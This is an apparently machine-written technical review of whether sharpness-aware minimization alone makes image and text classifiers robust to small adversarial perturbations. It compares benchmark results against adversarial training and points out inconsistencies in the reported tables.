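# Adversarial robustness from sharpness-aware minimization without adversarial training

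## Sharpness-aware minimization, adversarial attacks and adversarial training

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a method of training neural networks. Standard training searches for weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, that give a low error on the training data. SAM searches for weights at which the error stays low even when the weights change a little. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method to raise accuracy on new data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) later reported that image classifiers trained with SAM on ordinary images also resist very small input changes designed to cause errors better than normally trained classifiers do. They are still far less resistant than classifiers trained on attacked images.

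### Classifiers, losses and two kinds of gradient

An image classifier takes an image $x$, stored as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Much of the research on attacks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers.

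The loss $L(w; x, y)$ measures how badly a network with weights $w$ does on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_w L$, contains the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Standard training computes this gradient on a small batch of images, moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. An attacker needs the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which contains the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value in the image increases while the weights stay fixed. The same backward pass through the network can compute both gradients,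 and *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) relies on this. SAM uses only the weight gradient, so it is not obvious why training against steps in the weights should give any protection against steps in the input.

### One step of SAM

SAM replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss nearby:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+v)$$

Here $v$ is a change to the weights, $\|v\|_2$ is its Euclidean length, and $\rho$ is the weight radius. Sharpness is the gap between the worst loss within this radius and the loss at $w$, and a flat solution has low sharpness. Foret and colleagues motivate the objective with a theorem showing that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within the radius plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to $\rho$.

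The algorithm cannot search a neighbourhood in millions of dimensions exactly, so it treats the loss as linear over the short distance $\rho$. Under this approximation, the loss increases fastest in the direction of the gradient. One update then works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla_w L(w)$ on a batch.
2. Rescale it to length $\rho$ and add it to the weights. The shift is $\hat v = \rho\, g/\|g\|_2$, and it normally raises the loss.
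3. Compute a second gradient, $g'$, on the same batch at the shifted weights $w+\hat v$.
4. Go back to the original weights $w$ and subtract a small multiple of $g'$.

The last step is odd because it applies a gradient computed at one point to the weights at another. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, warn that, contrary to common belief, such a step doesn't necessarily reduce the worst loss in the neighbourhood. An exact derivative would also include how $\hat v$ changes with $w$. Foret and colleagues dropped that term for speed, and were surprised to find in an initial experiment that keeping it made the results worse. Chen and Zhou offer an explanation based on plots of the loss surface during training. From the original weights, $g'$ usually points closer to the nearby maximum than $g$ does, although the match is often rough.

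Foret and colleagues recommend $\rho = 0.05$ as a default and searched values from 0.01 to 0.5. Wei and colleagues used values up to 0.4 in their robustness experiments. The radius $\rho$ limits the length of the shift across all weights together, so in a network with 36 million weights, a shift of length 0.05 spread evenly moves each weight by less than 0.00001. In one of Foret and colleagues' comparisons, SAM cut the CIFAR-10 test error of a WideResNet, a common image network, from 2.2% to 1.6%.

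What does SAM penalize? Expanding the loss around $w$ gives

$$L(w+\hat v) = L(w) + \hat v^{\top} g + \tfrac12\, \hat v^{\top} H \hat v + \dots$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives and records the curvature of the loss. Since $\hat v$ is the gradient rescaled to length $\rho$, the middle term is $\rho\, g^{\top}g/\|g\|_2$, which is $\rho\|g\|_2$. To first order, then,

$$L_{\text{SAM}}(w) \approx L(w) + \rho\,\|\nabla_w L(w)\|_2 .$$

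SAM adds a penalty on the length of the weight gradient, $\rho\|g\|_2$, to the ordinary loss. The four-step algorithm agrees with this formula because the gradient at the shifted point is approximately $g + H\hat v$, or $g + \rho\, Hg/\|g\|_2$, and the second term is exactly the gradient of the penalty. For example, if the loss is $\tfrac12 a w^2$ for a single positive weight $w$, the ordinary gradient is $aw$ and the SAM gradient is $aw + a\rho$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the extra term is 0.5 in a steep valley with $a = 10$ and 0.05 in a shallow one with $a = 1$.

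In *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the formula's gradient-length term dominates for most of training and that the curvature term becomes comparable only late, when gradients are small. They regard this as a defect because the gradient is close to zero at a minimum, so flatness there depends only on curvature. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) warns that the gradient penalty is a very poor approximation to the SAM loss when $\rho$ is not close to zero. This caveat applies most to the large radii used in robustness experiments. The formula still indicates the direction in which SAM pushes, and it matters for robustness because, under certain conditions, the loss of a network with small weight gradients also rises slowly when the input changes.

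### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defences, defines a successful attack on an image $x$ as a change $\delta$ from an allowed set that makes the top-scoring class differ from the correct one. The allowed set must be small enough that the true label stays the same. The attacker in *RobustBench* also knows everything about the network, including its weights.

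The allowed set usually contains every $\delta$ whose size, measured by a chosen norm, is at most an attack budget $\epsilon$ (epsilon). The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. A change of 1/255 is therefore one level, the smallest step the file can record. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

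An $\ell_2$ budget is a total that the attacker can distribute across the image's colour values. With a budget of 128/255 (about 0.5), the attacker could change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or change every value by about 2.3/255.

RobustBench sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$, and these are still the reference points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), for example, reviews 98 defended models at the $\ell_\infty$ budget and 20 at the $\ell_2$ budget. Wei and colleagues tested their SAM models with much smaller budgets (1/255 and 2/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 and 32/255 for $\ell_2$). An $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by little more than half a level, which is less than the smallest change an image file can store.

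*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why changes this small can matter. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and a budget of 8/255, the sum grows by about 96 times $m$. Random changes of the same size would largely cancel out.

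### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this reasoning into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the input gradient once and moves every colour value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(w;x,y))$$

This is the worst possible $\ell_\infty$ change for a linear model with two classes. For a deep network, it is an approximation that treats the loss as linear, as SAM does when it shifts the weights. SAM's shift is in effect a one-step attack on the weights with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\rho$.

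Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Whenever a step leaves the allowed set, the attack moves the image back to the nearest allowed point, which the operator $\Pi$ denotes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(w;x^t,y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the attack often starts from a random point within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard tool. In that paper, the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 depended heavily on the attack. It was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

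Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is generally infeasible. If one attack fails on an image, another may still succeed, so every measured figure is an upper bound, and the same model can look more robust when tested with a weaker attack.

Running PGD for more steps does not always solve the problem. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes when a network assigns a probability very close to 1 to the correct class. Rounding can then turn the gradient into exact zeros, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its predictions.

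Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. FAB searches for the smallest change that produces an error, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One defence had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. It still classified 89.5% of images correctly under the cross-entropy version of PGD, but none under the version with the other loss.

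A network that fits its data very confidently can have tiny input gradients regardless of how robust it is, so a gain from SAM under AutoAttack is much better evidence of robustness than a gain under FGSM or a short run of PGD.

### Adversarial training and the cost of each method

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, set its objective beside SAM's. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data and the notation used above, the two are:

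$$\text{SAM:}\quad \min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(w+v;\,x,\,y)$$

$$\text{Adversarial training:}\quad \min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The symmetry between SAM and adversarial training is slightly less exact in practice. Written this way, SAM would look for a separate worst-case weight change for every image, just as adversarial training looks for a separate worst-case change to each image. But the algorithm of Foret and colleagues finds one weight change for a whole batch, or one for each processor's share of it.

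Adversarial training needs worst-case perturbations rather than random ones, as an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits shows. A normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

The methods differ in compute mainly because they need different numbers of forward and backward passes per weight update. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), adversarial training with $T$-step PGD needs $T$ forward-backward passes for the attack and one more for the update.

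| Method | Change before each update | Gradient computations per update |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 1 |
| SAM | one step in the weights | 2 |
| Single-step adversarial training | one step in the inputs | 2 |
| Adversarial training with 10-step PGD | ten steps in the inputs | 11 |

Counting arithmetic operations narrows the gap slightly, because an attack step doesn't need the weight gradient, only the input gradient. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts a standard training step at about three times the arithmetic of one forward pass. It puts a step of a common variant of adversarial training with ten PGD steps at about 27 times, which is nine times as much as the standard step. By the same count, a SAM step takes about as much arithmetic as six forward passes, and a training step with a single-step attack requires about as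 much as five.

Wei and colleagues present lower computation as one of SAM's advantages over adversarial training. SAM does need less computation than multi-step PGD training, but no less than single-step training, although the single-step method is fragile. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 model on plain FGSM examples and measured a robust accuracy of 0% under PGD at 8/255. Starting each attack from a random point and taking a step of 10/255 raised robust accuracy to 46.1% after 12 minutes of training, compared with 50.7% after 69 minutes for seven-step PGD with the same engineering shortcuts. With a step of 16/255, robust accuracy collapsed again, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the random start stops working at larger perturbation budgets.

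SAM's firmer advantage is in clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified images. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The best defended model in Bunzel's review reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. But across all the models at that limit, clean accuracy averages 7.6 percentage points lower than in undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

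## The case that SAM alone gives useful robustness

Many people who train image classifiers will not give up several points of clean accuracy for protection against attacks they may never face. Having ruled out adversarial training, they are choosing between SAM and standard training. In a 2023 workshop paper, Wei and colleagues argue for SAM in this situation, calling it a "lightweight substitute" for adversarial training when clean accuracy must not fall and computation must not increase significantly. Zhang and colleagues, a team of six that includes Wei and both coauthors, repeated the claim at ICML in 2024 with many more experiments. They recommend SAM where accuracy matters most but some robustness is welcome.

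For this argument to work, SAM has to match standard training on clean images and beat it on attacked ones. A user who switches then gives up only training time. SAM does not have to come close to adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues concede that a large gap remains.

### Experiments with an 18-layer network

Zhang and colleagues ran most of their tests on PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. They trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 75 and 90. For SAM, they tried weight radii from 0.1 to 0.5, so even the smallest was twice the usual default of 0.05. They report averages over three runs, with standard deviations below half a point.

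Their main test was AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255. They ran it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same image size, with 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9 / 13.9 | 76.0 / 3.4 | – |
| SGD | 94.5 / 31.7 | 76.5 / 11.4 | 57.4 / 2.5 |
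| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 95.4 / 43.6 | 77.7 / 19.6 | – |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.2$ | 95.5 / 48.1 | 78.8 / 20.2 | – |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.3$ | 95.4 / 47.8 | 78.7 / 22.6 | – |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7 / 51.8 | 78.7 / 25.4 | 57.9 / 10.3 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.5$ | 94.5 / 58.4 | 77.8 / 30.1 | 57.7 / 10.4 |

In every column, SAM's clean accuracy is at least as high as SGD's, and its robust accuracy is much higher. With $\rho = 0.4$, SAM raises robust accuracy by 20.1 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 7.8 on Tiny ImageNet.

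Only a small part of SAM's robustness gain comes from its better clean accuracy, which leaves more correctly classified images that could survive an attack. On CIFAR-10, 34% of the images that the SGD model classifies correctly survive AutoAttack, compared with 55% for SAM at $\rho = 0.4$. On CIFAR-100, the share rises from 15% to 32%.

On CIFAR-10, SAM with $\rho = 0.4$ beats SGD by 17.1 points under ten-step PGD and by 20.1 points under AutoAttack at the same $\ell_2$ budget. AutoAttack includes a search without gradients, so SAM's advantage would shrink under it if SAM only weakened the gradients that attacks follow. Under FGSM, a much weaker attack that Zhang and colleagues ran with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255, the difference is only 6.2 points.

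SAM also improved robustness to two attacks of a different kind. StAdv bends the image slightly, moving pixels instead of recolouring them, and SAM raised robust accuracy against it from 35.2% to 54.9%. Pixle rearranges pixels and needs no access to gradients. SAM raised robust accuracy against it only from 10.0% to 14.3%, even though Pixle had at most five iterations per image. SAM's benefit therefore extends beyond small colour changes, but it does not protect much against an attack that makes large changes to a few places in the image.

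SAM's measured robust accuracy is higher in absolute terms at half the main budget, an $\ell_2$ radius of 16/255. Using ten-step PGD, Wei and colleagues found that SAM at $\rho = 0.4$ reached 84.0% on CIFAR-10, against 76.1% for standard training, and 57.0% on CIFAR-100, against 44.5%. They did not run AutoAttack at this budget, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

On CIFAR-10, a change far too small for a person to notice still makes the SAM model misclassify almost half of the images it would otherwise get right. On Tiny ImageNet, SAM quadruples robust accuracy, but the model still fails on nine images in ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest in their impact statement that the finding could matter for healthcare, finance and autonomous systems. Their results don't go that far, since a real attacker in those fields has no reason to keep changes within 32/255. Still, a user choosing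 between two networks with the same clean accuracy should prefer the one that is harder to fool.

### Adam or SGD as the baseline

The paper's opening comparison makes the effect look larger than this. Zhang and colleagues introduce their finding with a rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 3.4% to 25.4%, more than sevenfold. The 3.4% comes from a network trained with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight separately. SGD, the other standard optimizer in their tests, gives 11.4%, which SAM slightly more than doubles.

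So 8 of the 22 points between Adam and SAM come from replacing Adam with SGD, not from sharpness-aware training. On CIFAR-10, that replacement adds 17.8 points, almost as much as moving from SGD to SAM with $\rho = 0.4$. Zhang and colleagues mention that other researchers had also found SGD more robust than Adam, and their main tables include both baselines, so readers can compare SAM with SGD directly. SGD is the fairer baseline because it is the stronger of the two and because Wei and colleagues had used it as their only baseline a year earlier.

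The Adam result also matters because the two standard networks on CIFAR-10 differ by 0.6 points in clean accuracy but by a factor of more than two in robust accuracy. Ordinary training choices evidently affect robustness a great deal at this tiny budget while barely changing clean accuracy. SAM is one such choice, and these experiments don't show that only SAM can produce a gain this large.

### Weight radius and variants of SAM

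Robust accuracy mostly rises with the weight radius $\rho$, while clean accuracy rises and then falls. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the robustness gained at $\rho = 0.4$ is already present at $\rho = 0.1$. SAM has significantly better clean accuracy than standard training at the smaller radii, but on CIFAR-10 its lead over SGD is only 0.2 points at $\rho = 0.4$, which is within the variation between runs, and is gone at $\rho = 0.5$. Zhang and colleagues write that all their SAM models have significantly better clean accuracy, which is not true at these two larger radii.

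Whether SAM improves robustness without reducing clean accuracy therefore depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-10, switching from SGD to SAM at $\rho = 0.4$ loses no clean accuracy. Increasing $\rho$ from 0.2, SAM's most accurate radius, to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by 0.8 points and raises robust accuracy by another 3.7 points. For a user who puts accuracy first, $\rho = 0.2$ is the best choice, since it beats SGD by 1.0 point on clean images and by 16.4 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the trade-off appears at a larger radius, with clean accuracy practically flat from 0.2 to 0.4 and about a point lower at 0.5.

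Zhang and colleagues also tested two variants of SAM on CIFAR-10. Efficient SAM (ESAM) perturbs only a random subset of the weights and uses only the more informative examples. According to Wang and colleagues, this roughly halves SAM's computation. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) measures the change to each weight relative to that weight's size, so that it ignores changes of scale that do not affect the output. For example, in a network with normalization layers, doubling all the weights of a layer can leave every prediction unchanged but change the sharpness that ordinary SAM measures.

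The comparison between SAM and these variants contains the most obvious error in the paper. The robust accuracy of SAM at $\rho = 0.3$ under AutoAttack is 47.8% in the main CIFAR-10 table but 57.8% in the table of variants. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because the same model scored 53.5% under ten-step PGD with the same budget, and accuracy under AutoAttack should not be higher than under a short run of PGD. The main table's average over all seven attacks, 47.5%, is also correct only if the AutoAttack figure is 47.8%.

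This looks like a typing error, but correcting it changes the ranking at $\rho = 0.3$ from a SAM lead to an ESAM lead of 5.3 points. ESAM then reaches 53.1%, with a clean accuracy of 95.2%. Both figures are higher than SAM's at $\rho = 0.4$, which makes ESAM, the variant that needs less compute, the most attractive entry for a user who wants to keep clean accuracy above 95%. The text and the table are also inconsistent on StAdv. Zhang and colleagues write that ESAM was the most robust against it, at 49.6%, but they list 54.9% and 55.8% for ordinary SAM at the two largest radii.

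ASAM did worst of the three under AutoAttack, with 36.4% at $\rho = 0.1$ and 44.2% at $\rho = 0.5$. The comparison is not quite fair, because ASAM measures its radius relative to the size of the weights. Most weights in a trained network are much smaller than 1, so the same $\rho$ allows a shorter shift than in SAM. ASAM may need a larger radius, since its clean and robust accuracy were both highest at the largest radius tested. Its clean accuracy there, 95.7%, was the best of any model in the comparison.

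The 58.4% for SAM at $\rho = 0.5$ also deserves some caution, because it appears only in the table that contains the error and has no PGD result to check it against. The corresponding rise on CIFAR-100, from 25.4% to 30.1%, makes it plausible, but raising $\rho$ from 0.4 to 0.5 added almost nothing on Tiny ImageNet. The result at $\rho = 0.4$ is safer to cite.

Zhang and colleagues add that the most efficient SAM methods run faster than fast single-step adversarial training. The difference hardly matters for a network the size of ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues measured about 9 seconds per epoch when training one with SAM on a single RTX 5090 graphics card, or 15 minutes for 100 epochs. Speed becomes a serious reason to prefer SAM only with much larger models, for which there is less evidence that SAM gives robustness.

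### Larger networks

Zhang and colleagues compared three architectures on CIFAR-10: PreActResNet-18, the wider and deeper WideResNet-28-10, and DeiT, a vision transformer. SAM raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 43.6% in the PreActResNet-18, from 39.6% to 42.0% in the WideResNet, and from 21.3% to 24.2% in DeiT. The gain was about 12 points in the small residual network and less than 3 in the other two. Those two gained more against StAdv than against AutoAttack, at 4.7 points for the WideResNet and 8.4 for DeiT.

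This table seems to mix two attack budgets. Its caption gives 1/255, which would be an $\ell_\infty$ budget, but the SGD and SAM ($\rho = 0.1$) figures for PreActResNet-18 are identical to those in the main table for an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255. The adversarially trained model's 81.4% is higher than the 79.7% it scored under $\ell_2$ PGD, and fits an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 1/255 much better. The figures alone don't show which budget applies to the WideResNet and DeiT.

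This probably doesn't change the direction of the conclusion, as long as SGD and SAM faced the same attack within each architecture. A gain of 2.4 points is several times the variation between runs. It is also smaller than the gain for PreActResNet-18 under either reading, because SAM at $\rho = 0.1$ improved that network by 8.3 points under $\ell_\infty$ PGD at 1/255. However, a precise comparison between architectures is not possible.

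The WideResNet result may be weak partly because of the radius. WideResNet-28-10 has roughly three times as many weights as PreActResNet-18, so a shift of the same total length moves each weight less on average. If Zhang and colleagues used $\rho = 0.1$ for all three architectures, as the PreActResNet-18 row suggests, the larger network was trained with a weaker perturbation. A test at $\rho = 0.4$ would show whether a larger radius restores the gain. DeiT reached only 69% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 25 points below PreActResNet-18. It is poorly trained by current standards, so its result is weak evidence that the effect carries over to transformers.

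### Segmentation and text classification

Zhang and colleagues extended the tests to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They trained the segmentation network DeepLabv3 on two datasets with weight radii from 0.01 to 0.05, about a tenth of those for classification. The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each class divided by the area the two cover together, averaged over the classes.

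On VOC2012, SAM with $\rho = 0.05$ raised the score under $\ell_\infty$ PGD at 1/255 from 37.7 to 40.4. It also raised the clean score from 66.9 to 68.6, so much of the improvement under attack may come from a better model overall. Under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 1, about eight times the one for classification, the score rose from 47.1 to 50.6. On the Stanford background dataset, SAM did best under the $\ell_\infty$ attack at $\rho = 0.02$, scoring 58.7 compared with 57.3 for SGD, and larger radii did worse. These differences all favour SAM, but they are small and were measured with ten-step PGD, without the stronger check that AutoAttack provides for classifiers.

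SAM does better in the text experiment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative. They used the AdamW optimizer with and without SAM, which removes the baseline problem of the image tests, and set $\rho$ to the default of 0.05. They ran two attacks that replace words in a review until the predicted label changes. One searches for replacements with a particle swarm and the other with a genetic algorithm.

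SAM lowered the success rate of the particle-swarm attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and that of the genetic attack from 84.1% to 74.5%. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 84.4% without SAM and 84.6% with it. SAM also compared unusually well with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on data that included adversarial reviews, using a different attack for each model, and none of them beat SAM against both test attacks. The model trained on particle-swarm examples did slightly better than SAM against that attack, at 16.9%, but the genetic attack succeeded against it 86.8% of the time.

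The experiment gives a case outside images where SAM helps at its ordinary radius, against attacks that have no numerical budget. It does not show that SAM rivals adversarial training on text in general, because the comparison only added a fixed set of adversarial examples to the data, which is a weaker procedure than attacking the current model at every training step. The genetic attack also still succeeded on three reviews out of four.

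### Conflicting baselines and later tests

The workshop paper and the conference paper both report ten-step PGD results for PreActResNet-18, but their results differ. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published a third set of measurements, which they made using the conference paper's protocol while testing a new variant of SAM. The table compares robust accuracy for standard training (with SGD) and SAM at $\rho = 0.4$.

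| Dataset and budget | 2023 workshop: standard / SAM | 2024 conference: standard / SAM | 2026 retest: SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 1/255 | 39.6 / 56.1 | 37.9 / 56.4 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 32/255 | 51.7 / 64.4 | 41.5 / 58.6 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 1/255 | 13.6 / 28.3 | 13.3 / 29.5 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ 32/255 | 21.2 / 36.2 | 17.0 / 31.8 | 36.3 |

The $\ell_\infty$ figures agree within about two points, but the $\ell_2$ figures differ more. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ score in the conference paper is 10.2 points lower for standard training and 5.8 points lower for SAM at $\rho = 0.4$. Random variation between runs cannot explain this, since the standard deviation was below half a point in both papers and clean accuracy barely changed. The most likely cause is a stronger $\ell_2$ attack in the conference paper. It would lower every model's score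 and affect the least robust models most, which fits the larger drop for standard training.

Wang and colleagues note that neither paper states the step size of the attack at test time, which may explain the difference. Ten steps of PGD can move an image by at most ten times the step size, so if the steps are too small, the attack never reaches the edge of its perturbation budget. If they are too large, it keeps overshooting the best point. Wang and colleagues took the step size from the evaluation script in the public code and reproduced the workshop paper's $\ell_2$ results almost exactly, but missed those of the conference paper by about five points.

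Estimates of SAM's advantage vary by attack and by paper. For $\ell_2$ PGD on CIFAR-10, the advantage is 12.7 points in the workshop paper and 17.1 in the conference paper. On CIFAR-100, it is 15.0 and 14.8. None of these discrepancies reverses the result, and the missing PGD step size doesn't affect the AutoAttack comparison, because AutoAttack's versions of PGD set their own. For this network at this budget, a fair summary is a gain of roughly 13 to 20 points on CIFAR-10 and about 15 on CIFAR-100.

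At least one other slip seems to come from text carried over from the workshop paper to the conference paper. Zhang and colleagues write that even the mildest $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.8 points. That figure matches the workshop results, but the table in the conference paper shows a drop of 4.4 points.

The 2026 retest supports the earlier work on one point only, the robust accuracy of the SAM model. Wang and colleagues did not include a network trained with SGD in this test, so they could not measure the gain over standard training, and they did not run AutoAttack. Their interest was in their own method, Loss-Equated SAM (LE-SAM). It fixes the amount $\sigma$ by which the loss should rise, to first order, and works out the radius from it at every step:

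$$\rho_t = \frac{\sigma}{\|\nabla_w L\|_2}$$

In LE-SAM, the radius shrinks when the gradient is long and grows when it is short. This keeps the first-order rise in the loss at a constant $\sigma$, so the penalty on gradient length drops out of the training signal and the curvature term remains. LE-SAM was more robust than SAM in all four tests, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. This suggests that the benefit does not come from the gradient-length penalty alone, but the evidence is weak. Wang and colleagues chose a different $\sigma$ for each dataset but used a single radius for SAM, and differences this small could disappear with another choice of radius.

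*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent support. It tests a deeper network, ResNet50, on CIFAR-10 with a longer attack, 100-step PGD. The attack was also targeted, so it had to push each image into one particular wrong class. This is harder than causing any error, so robust accuracy tends to be higher and is not comparable with the figures above. Crawford and colleagues agree that SAM protects a network against some adversarial examples, but they dispute Zhang and colleagues' explanation that SAM teaches the network more robust features. They argue that SAM removes blind spots peculiar to one trained model.

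## The case that adversarial training remains far stronger

SAM's gains over standard training may be real but still too small to count as a defence. Much of the evidence for this view comes from researchers who recommend SAM. For each dataset, Wei and colleagues adversarially trained eight networks, each with a different attack budget, and tested them with the same ten-step PGD attack they used on their SAM networks. They treat adversarial training as an upper bound for SAM rather than a baseline, so they say little about how the two compare at each budget.

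### Robust accuracy as the budget grows

The table shows five of these networks. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, then on CIFAR-100. The attacks are ordered roughly from least to most severe, left to right, since changing every value in an image by 1/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 55/255.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_2$ 16/255 | $\ell_2$ 32/255 | $\ell_\infty$ 1/255 | $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 |
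|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6 / 76.9 | 76.1 / 44.5 | 51.7 / 21.2 | 39.6 / 13.6 | 8.9 / 1.7 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 57.0 | 64.4 / 36.2 | 56.1 / 28.3 | 15.6 / 6.5 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ 16/255 | 94.5 / 74.8 | 90.3 / 66.3 | 84.5 / 57.7 | 82.2 / 52.8 | 61.7 / 31.4 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ 1/255 | 93.7 / 73.1 | 90.5 / 67.4 | 86.4 / 61.5 | 86.4 / 60.4 | 75.5 / 46.6 |
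| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 84.2 / 60.4 | 82.5 / 57.0 | 80.8 / 54.3 | 81.5 / 55.1 | 78.4 / 50.4 |

The SAM network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 56.1% to 15.6% when the $\ell_\infty$ budget doubles from 1/255 to 2/255. The standard network's accuracy falls from 39.6% to 8.9%, so SAM's lead shrinks from 16.5 points to 6.7. The network trained adversarially at 8/255 loses only 3.1 points. On CIFAR-100, SAM's lead over standard training shrinks from 14.7 points to 4.8, while the accuracy of the network trained adversarially at 8/255 falls from 55.1% to 50.4%.

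The ratio of SAM's robust accuracy to that of standard training grows with the perturbation budget, from 1.4 to 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.1 to 3.8 on CIFAR-100. But this ratio becomes misleading when both accuracies approach zero. The 3.8 on CIFAR-100 is at a budget of 2/255, where the SAM network still fails on more than 93% of images.

SAM's lead is small when attacks are very weak or very strong. The two CIFAR-10 networks are equally accurate with no attack, and both fail against a large enough change. Across the four attacks in the table, SAM leads on CIFAR-10 by 7.9, 12.7, 16.5 and 6.7 points. On CIFAR-100, its lead peaks at 15.0 points at an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255. Zhang and colleagues later used this budget for their main test, so their headline results come from close to the point where SAM helps most.

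SAM only slightly increases the perturbation size at which accuracy collapses. On CIFAR-10, the standard network scores 39.6% at 1/255. Interpolating between the measured budgets suggests that the SAM network drops to the same score at about 1.4/255, a difference of less than half of one colour level.

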